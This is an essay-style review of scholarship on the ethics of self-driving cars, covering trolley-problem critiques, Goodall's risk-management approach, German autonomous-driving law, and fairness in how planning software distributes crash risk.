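Bonnefon and colleagues would accept what a car does in a dilemma if it has followed the principles of risk distribution throughout the events leading to the crash, and if no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. They did not try to specify the right outcome in every case. They also went further than the Germans on fairness. The German argument about vaccination requires equal reductions in risk, whereas Bonnefon and colleagues allow larger reductions for people who start out in more danger. For example, if cyclists suffer more than their share of deaths for the time they spend on the road, regulators may require cars to give them extra room, provided that total harm to other road users does not rise.

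### German law since 2021

Germany's law on autonomous driving, which took effect in July 2021, defines autonomous vehicles as those that perform the driving task without a person driving (quoted in Kirchmair, 2021, *Mit Auto-Autos gegen die Klimakrise?*). According to Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, the law is meant to provide a framework for Level 4, at which a car drives itself under defined conditions. The government's bill (Bundesrat, 2021) requires official approval of both the vehicle and the area where it will drive. This fits the commission's third rule, that automated driving systems need official licensing and monitoring.

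Complaints about the approval process continued in 2026. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, asked for a simpler way to extend an approved area to neighbouring streets without a new application each time. It also wanted companies, not only individuals, to be able to act as a vehicle's technical supervisor. In the longer term, it wanted a single approval valid across the European Union.

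### A magazine article for students

Goodall's *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* (2016) begins with a hypothetical lawsuit in 2034. A drunk pedestrian fell in front of an automated car, which had no time to brake and killed him. The car could have swerved across a double yellow line and hit an empty automated car instead. The family's lawyer asks the lead software designer why it didn't.

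Courts don't ask human drivers this, because a driver in the last moments before a crash is acting on instinct. But a computer leaves records, and California already required companies testing automated vehicles to hand over the 30 seconds of sensor data before any collision. The designer can't simply answer that the car obeyed the law, since the law gives little guidance on those last moments. Virginia lets a driver cross the line if the movement "can be made safely", which leaves the developer to decide what counts as safe. The car might calculate a 98% or 99.99% probability that the other lane is clear, and engineers must choose how high that probability has to be for each kind of obstacle.

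Goodall doesn't work this out, but a class could do so with a figure from the article. The US Department of Transportation recommended spending up to $9.1 million to prevent one death. Suppose that crossing the line when the lane is not clear costs one life:

- At 98% confidence, crossing has an expected cost of $182,000 (0.02 × $9.1 million). Hitting the pedestrian costs $9.1 million, so the car should cross.
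- At 99.99% confidence, the expected cost is still $910. That is too much to pay to avoid a plastic bag, so the car should stay in its lane.

The article then gives students reasons to distrust this sort of arithmetic. In a 2014 patent, Google described a car that drives between a large truck and a small car and moves slightly towards the small one. This lowers the total risk but puts more of it on the small car because of its size. In another case, software sets how much room to give pedestrians in each district based on past legal settlements. If people in poor districts settled for less because they were poor, the software gives them less room and makes their streets more dangerous, although nobody intended it.

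Goodall also brings back his two motorcyclists: a car that treated all lives alike would give more room to the one without a helmet.

These examples suit a class because they need only simple multiplication and no background in philosophy, and several involve ordinary driving. A teacher might add Foot's original trolley problem, since the article describes a different version, in which someone throws a fat man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The class could also discuss Goodall's optimistic claim that the ethics of road automation is a solvable problem. He points to the rules for allocating donated organs and for exempting farmers and teachers from the military draft, which show that officials can make such choices but not that they made them well.

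A Georgia Tech computing course had the full article on its website in spring 2022, as a printout dated November 2018. It is unclear from the copy alone whether students had to read it or what they thought of it, and one course is not enough to estimate how widely the article is taught.

In *Engineers’ Roles and Responsibilities in Automated Vehicle Ethics*, Whitmore, Samaras and colleagues (2022) compared the ethics codes of five engineering societies with the problems that automated vehicles raise. They concluded that the codes oblige engineers to consider, identify, quantify, mitigate and communicate risks to the public. In their view, research on the technology had concentrated on crashes and neglected wider effects, such as how engineers design roads for these vehicles. They called the trolley problem simplistic and overused, but credited it with drawing attention to the ethics of automated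 vehicles and so making room for more important questions. They cited Goodall's work from 2016 and 2017 for this last point, and also cited him for the view that automated vehicles will reduce crashes overall.

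## Whether crash dilemmas are the right way to frame the ethics of driving

Crash dilemmas drew newspapers and philosophers to the ethics of automated vehicles, but Goodall (2016) warned in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* that critics could dismiss the whole subject just by attacking the trolley problem. He listed his own first paper among the works that used similar examples.

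He still saw two uses for such cases. One is to find out why people judge as they do. Many people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing a fat man off a bridge to stop it. If researchers replace the push with a trapdoor, so that nobody touches the man, they can see whether physical contact makes the difference. The other is to test a proposed policy in extreme conditions, as the case of the two motorcyclists does for a policy of always minimising harm.

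Goodall then reports four common criticisms of the trolley problem as a model for driving:

- It allows only two choices.
- Its outcomes are certain.
- It assumes that the car knows everything about its surroundings.
- It almost never happens.

He concedes a good deal to the first three. A car that meets a child in a tunnel could swerve as far as possible without hitting the wall, and the child might move. A real car also works with estimates. In one of his examples, the car estimates a 90% chance that a pedestrian is on the sidewalk ahead, a 70% chance that, if so, she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. The chance that she ends up in the road is then 63% (0.9 × 0.7), against a 2% chance of a car in the blind spot. If either would mean a collision, the car should change lanes unless hitting the other car is more than 31.5 times as bad as hitting her.

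Goodall extends his second 2014 paper's answer to the objection that crash dilemmas are rare. A car's position in its lane, the room it gives a pedestrian and its distance from the car in front all carry some risk. Because software makes the same choice every time, even a slight imbalance in risk affects who gets hurt over many miles.

### The price of a lane change

Goodall's alternative is risk management, which means estimating the size and probability of each risk and then deciding how to balance them. His example comes from a 2015 Google patent. A car has stopped behind a large truck that blocks its view of the traffic signal. From the left lane it could see whether the truck is waiting at a red light or has stopped for some other reason, but moving there has dangers of its own. The patent scores them like this:

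| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The car loses its current camera view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| The car loses information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
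| The move interferes with a right turn at the signal | 50 | 100% if the car plans to turn, otherwise 0% | 50 or 0 |

The first six penalties add up to 8. If the car is going straight on, it should move when a view of the signal is worth more than 8 points. If it plans to turn right, the view has to be worth more than 58.

The magnitudes contain moral judgements. Hitting a pedestrian counts 2,000 times as much as interfering with a right turn. Goodall quotes two US government figures, $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's travel time. If the pedestrian dies, the ratio implies that disrupting the turn costs $4,700, or about 353 hours of a passenger's time, which is far too much. Goodall says the magnitudes are only examples, so we can't infer anything from this about Google's actual cars. But anyone with the table can find and correct the excessive value,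 and he counts this transparency as an advantage over systems that learn in ways nobody can inspect.

He also thinks risk management handles uncertainty better than ranked rules do. He discusses a design by Gerdes and Thornton in which a car's first priority is to avoid pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects. If such a car were about to collide with another vehicle, it might accelerate for a 1% chance of escape, even though braking would make the collision much milder. The ranked rules in the first phase of Goodall's 2014 proposal have the same weakness if a car applies them without regard to probability.

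### Who bears the risk

Goodall admits that adding up risks can treat people unfairly. He returns to the example of Google's car, which keeps closer to small cars than to trucks. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes than truck drivers, without having been asked to agree to it. He thinks the public might accept this if the manufacturer explained how and why the software distributes risk.

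Following distance raises a similar problem. A car might leave a larger gap behind vehicles that do unusually severe damage to others in a crash. Since heavy vehicles do the most damage, the car could end up hitting smaller, cheaper cars more often, and their owners may be poorer.

To catch such cases, Goodall recommends seven questions from Hansson, whose work on radiation protection he had used in 2014. They include whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, whether they had a say, and whether the decision-maker gains from their exposure. The lane position does badly on all three. The small car's driver doesn't benefit and had no say, while the manufacturer can offer its own customers more distance from the truck. The questions expose the unfairness but don't determine how many points to deduct for it.

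Another difficulty is that the $9.4 million is a sum for preventing one expected death among many people. Paying it does not entitle anyone to kill somebody, and most people ignore it when deciding whether to rescue trapped miners. Goodall therefore suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. This departs from his 2014 formula, which scores a 1% risk of death for each of 100 people the same as one certain death.

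### Whether uncertainty makes trolley cases useless

In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Nyholm and Smids identified three differences between trolley cases and crash algorithms. They drew on both of Goodall's 2014 papers for the premises that crashes will happen and that programming for them is an ethical choice. They also thanked him for comments.

The first difference between trolley cases and crash algorithms is that a bystander at a switch decides alone and immediately, knowing only a few facts, whereas many people plan a crash algorithm in advance and can consider anything relevant. Goodall had made much the same point in 2014. The second is that trolley cases ignore moral and legal responsibility. This criticism applies to Goodall's formula, which has no separate term for fault. In the bridge case, the formula counts the bus passengers the same whether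 the bus or the car drifted out of its lane.

The third difference is certainty. Nyholm and Smids describe a car with five passengers that can avoid an oncoming truck only by driving onto a sidewalk where an elderly man is walking. The car can't know the truck's exact weight, how slippery the road is, or whether the truck driver will brake or the man will step aside. They suggest that many people who would refuse to save the five if the man were certain to die would accept a 1% chance of killing him.

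Goodall's formula can't reproduce that judgement, although it has included probabilities since 2014 and so seems to escape this criticism. If every death counts as 1 and the truck would kill all five passengers, staying in the lane scores 5. Swerving scores 1 if the man is certain to die and 0.01 if his risk is 1%, so swerving is the better choice under the formula in both cases. For the answers to differ, the weight given to a death must also rise with its probability, as Goodall proposed in 2016.

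The best reply comes from Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. He models a car that is unsure which of several possible worlds it is in, such as one where a pedestrian steps into the road and one where she doesn't. For each action, the car calculates:

Σ cr(ωᵢ)u(xᵢ)

Here cr(ωᵢ) is the probability the car assigns to world i being the real one, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of the action's outcome in that world. The car takes the action with the highest expected value. This is Goodall's formula with moral value in place of harm. Keeling argues that trolley cases help to specify u, and that nobody can calculate expected value before deciding what is valuable.

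Keeling's reply works if the value of an outcome doesn't depend on how likely it was. The example of the man on the sidewalk suggests that for many people it does. Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough to include facts about how they came about, so u could assign one value to a death that followed a small risk and another to a death the car was certain to cause. But trolley cases contain only certain deaths, so they can't show how to value deaths that were unlikely.

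Keeling cites Goodall on both sides of the dispute. He uses the first 2014 paper as evidence that dilemmas could happen on real roads, and lists the 2016 paper among the challenges to trolley cases. That listing is odd, because the 2016 paper recommends testing policies against extreme cases, a practice he also defends. Keeling's version of Goodall's bridge case omits one of the three options, trying to squeeze past the bus, which is the only one with an uncertain result.

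### Everyday driving

*Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) builds on the risk management proposal in Goodall's 2016 paper. Himmelreich attributes the four common criticisms to Goodall, who was mostly reporting what others said, and rejects the one about rarity. He argues that rare situations will still occur in the long run and that the car needs some program for them.

Himmelreich's own objection is that a trolley case requires both a crash the car can't avoid and enough control to select whom it harms. At low speed, the car may have time to select, but its passenger would probably survive hitting a wall, so the passenger and someone outside the car don't face equal harm. At a speed that would kill the passenger, the car may have too little control left. Himmelreich offers this only as a worry, because it depends on engineering facts he can't settle.

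The worry hardly applies to Goodall's 2014 example of a stopped car with a distracted driver approaching from behind. The stopped car has full control because it is standing still, and the danger comes from the other driver. The harms to its passenger and to the pedestrian ahead are unequal, but a programmer still has to decide whether the car moves.

Himmelreich also objects that a person answers a trolley case with their own moral judgment, while a divided society needs a political compromise. This objection applies to Goodall's first paper, which left the rules to experts and gave voters no role in setting them. Keeling replies that public acceptance is necessary but not sufficient, because the public might agree on something immoral.

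Himmelreich would rather study ordinary situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with a poor view. A human driver slows down by feel, but software needs a precise rule, and that rule governs every car that runs it. Goodall's two government figures show why this scale matters. Suppose slowing down delays one passenger by three seconds, a loss worth about 1.1 cents. Slowing down is then worthwhile if it prevents more than one death in roughly 850 million approaches. A driver who passes ten such crosswalks a day would take over 230,000 years to make that many approaches, while a million cars driving at the same rate of ten a day each would take 85 days.

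Software that copied human drivers would not solve the problem. Himmelreich cites studies in which drivers' willingness to yield varied with a pedestrian's age or race. Like Goodall in his magazine article, he worries that cars will drive less carefully in poor districts. Himmelreich's reason is that American courts award higher damages when the victim earned more.

### How the software reaches a choice

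In *The folly of trolleys*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, Roff (2018) argues that a trolley case is the wrong model for automated driving because it involves a single decision made with full knowledge. An automated vehicle probably uses a partially observed Markov decision process, in which its exact situation is always uncertain. It keeps a set of probabilities about what is around it, updates them with each sensor reading, and picks actions that should bring the most reward over a series of later steps.

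Roff's argument affects Goodall's formula, although Roff does not cite him. Because the formula scores one manoeuvre at a time, it leaves out any value that depends on what the car can do next. In the patent example, seeing the traffic signal has only that kind of value.

Roff's second argument is about how these systems learn, which takes many examples, including mistakes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon let a drone crash over 11,500 times so that it could learn to navigate, but nobody would train a car by letting it hit people. Simulated dilemmas avoid this harm, but someone must first tell the system which choice was right, and philosophers don't agree. The second phase of Goodall's 2014 proposal, in which a network learns from crashes that people have scored, has the same problem.

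But the rewards must still reflect how bad it is to hit a pedestrian compared with a wall. Roff accepts that engineers have to make such trade-offs, but thinks trolley cases distract them from wider effects, such as whether automated deliveries reach poor districts that lack grocery shops. Keeling concedes that no car could run an algorithm that takes trolley cases as its inputs. He wants philosophers to tell engineers which differences matter, such as that between killing and letting die, while the design is still under discussion. That is a reasonable use of trolley cases, although engineers must still turn those differences into rewards.

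In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Davnall (2019) uses vehicle dynamics to argue that there is usually no real dilemma, because braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how tyres grip and how little information is available to the car. If this is right, the case of the child in the tunnel needs no special moral calculation. The argument does not resolve the case of the stopped car, which cannot slow down any further.

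### Contrived cases and practical tests

De Freitas, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, call the dilemmas too contrived to inform engineering or policy. In a 2019 draft, they wrote that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm. Keeling answered the draft with a dilemma in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and an automated car could save the crowd by accelerating into the rider and killing him. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to hit him. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake instead, so something else must matter too, such as the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

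The example is persuasive, but it refutes a stronger claim than the one he quotes. Avoiding harm can be a driver's main safety goal without being the only thing that matters morally.

Keeling also compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which is useful even though no gas is ideal. Physicists checked that law against real gases, and ethics has no equivalent measurement, which weakens the comparison. Still, a case is not useless just because it is unrealistic. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, an article from the US National Academies, likewise argues that a critic has to identify a difference that stops us from applying our judgements about trolleys to cars.

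*From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* (De Freitas, Censi and colleagues, 2021) proposes replacing crash dilemmas with tests of a car's common sense, as part of testing whether it follows the rules of the road. These tests would change the dilemmas' premises but still use scenarios to diagnose behaviour. The co-authors include Bryant Walker Smith, whose mileage statistics Goodall had used in 2014. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless Dilemmas*, a trade-press report, they want cars to be "safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable, and explainable". Lin's fallen branch would make a good test, and it shows that these goals can conflict, since a car that always waits behind the branch is predictable and uniform but not reasonable.

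Early crashes give the critics some support. *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (Nyholm, 2018) describes the death of a Tesla driver in May 2016, when the car, in Autopilot mode, hit a white truck that its sensors had not detected. A crash algorithm can't choose between victims if the car hasn't detected that a crash is coming. One crash is little evidence of how often dilemmas occur, but this one shows that a car can kill someone without there being a dilemma.

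### Software that shares out risk

Some engineers have tried to build fairness into the planning software. Gibea and Uszkai (2026) write in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* that Geisslinger and colleagues developed an algorithm that uses probability-based predictions to estimate the risk of each possible route and distributes that risk fairly among road users.

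The car between the truck and the small car shows what such a planner has to decide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it can choose between two positions:

| Position | Truck driver's risk | Small-car driver's risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the small car | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Centre of the lane | 3 | 3 | 6 |

A planner keeps closer to the small car if it minimises total risk, but stays in the centre if it minimises the largest risk to any individual. It could combine the two aims by minimising the total risk plus w times the largest individual risk. The score is 5 + 4w for keeping closer to the small car and 6 + 3w for staying in the centre, so the car stays in the centre whenever w is greater than 1. Crash data can help estimate the risks, but somebody still has to choose w.

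This supports one of Gibea and Uszkai's criticisms. They cite Goodall when discussing attempts to replace ethical theory with risk, and object that these attempts still rely on moral assumptions. Their example is European regulation of bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some cars. The rules moved some risk from pedestrians to car occupants, on the assumption that pedestrians deserve more protection because they are more vulnerable. The criticism is sound, but Goodall had already said in his 2016 paper that risk management needs ethical principles and that developers should consult ethicists.

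Gibea and Uszkai want cars to have a working version of phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom. They argue that most of the situations automated vehicles already encounter are ordinary problems of coordination. Human drivers, for example, flash their headlights to let someone merge and use their hazard lights to say thank you. Some engineers try to teach such habits by having software imitate human drivers, but Gibea and Uszkai object that imitation alone gives engineers no ethical guidance. Goodall raised a similar objection to such software in 2014.
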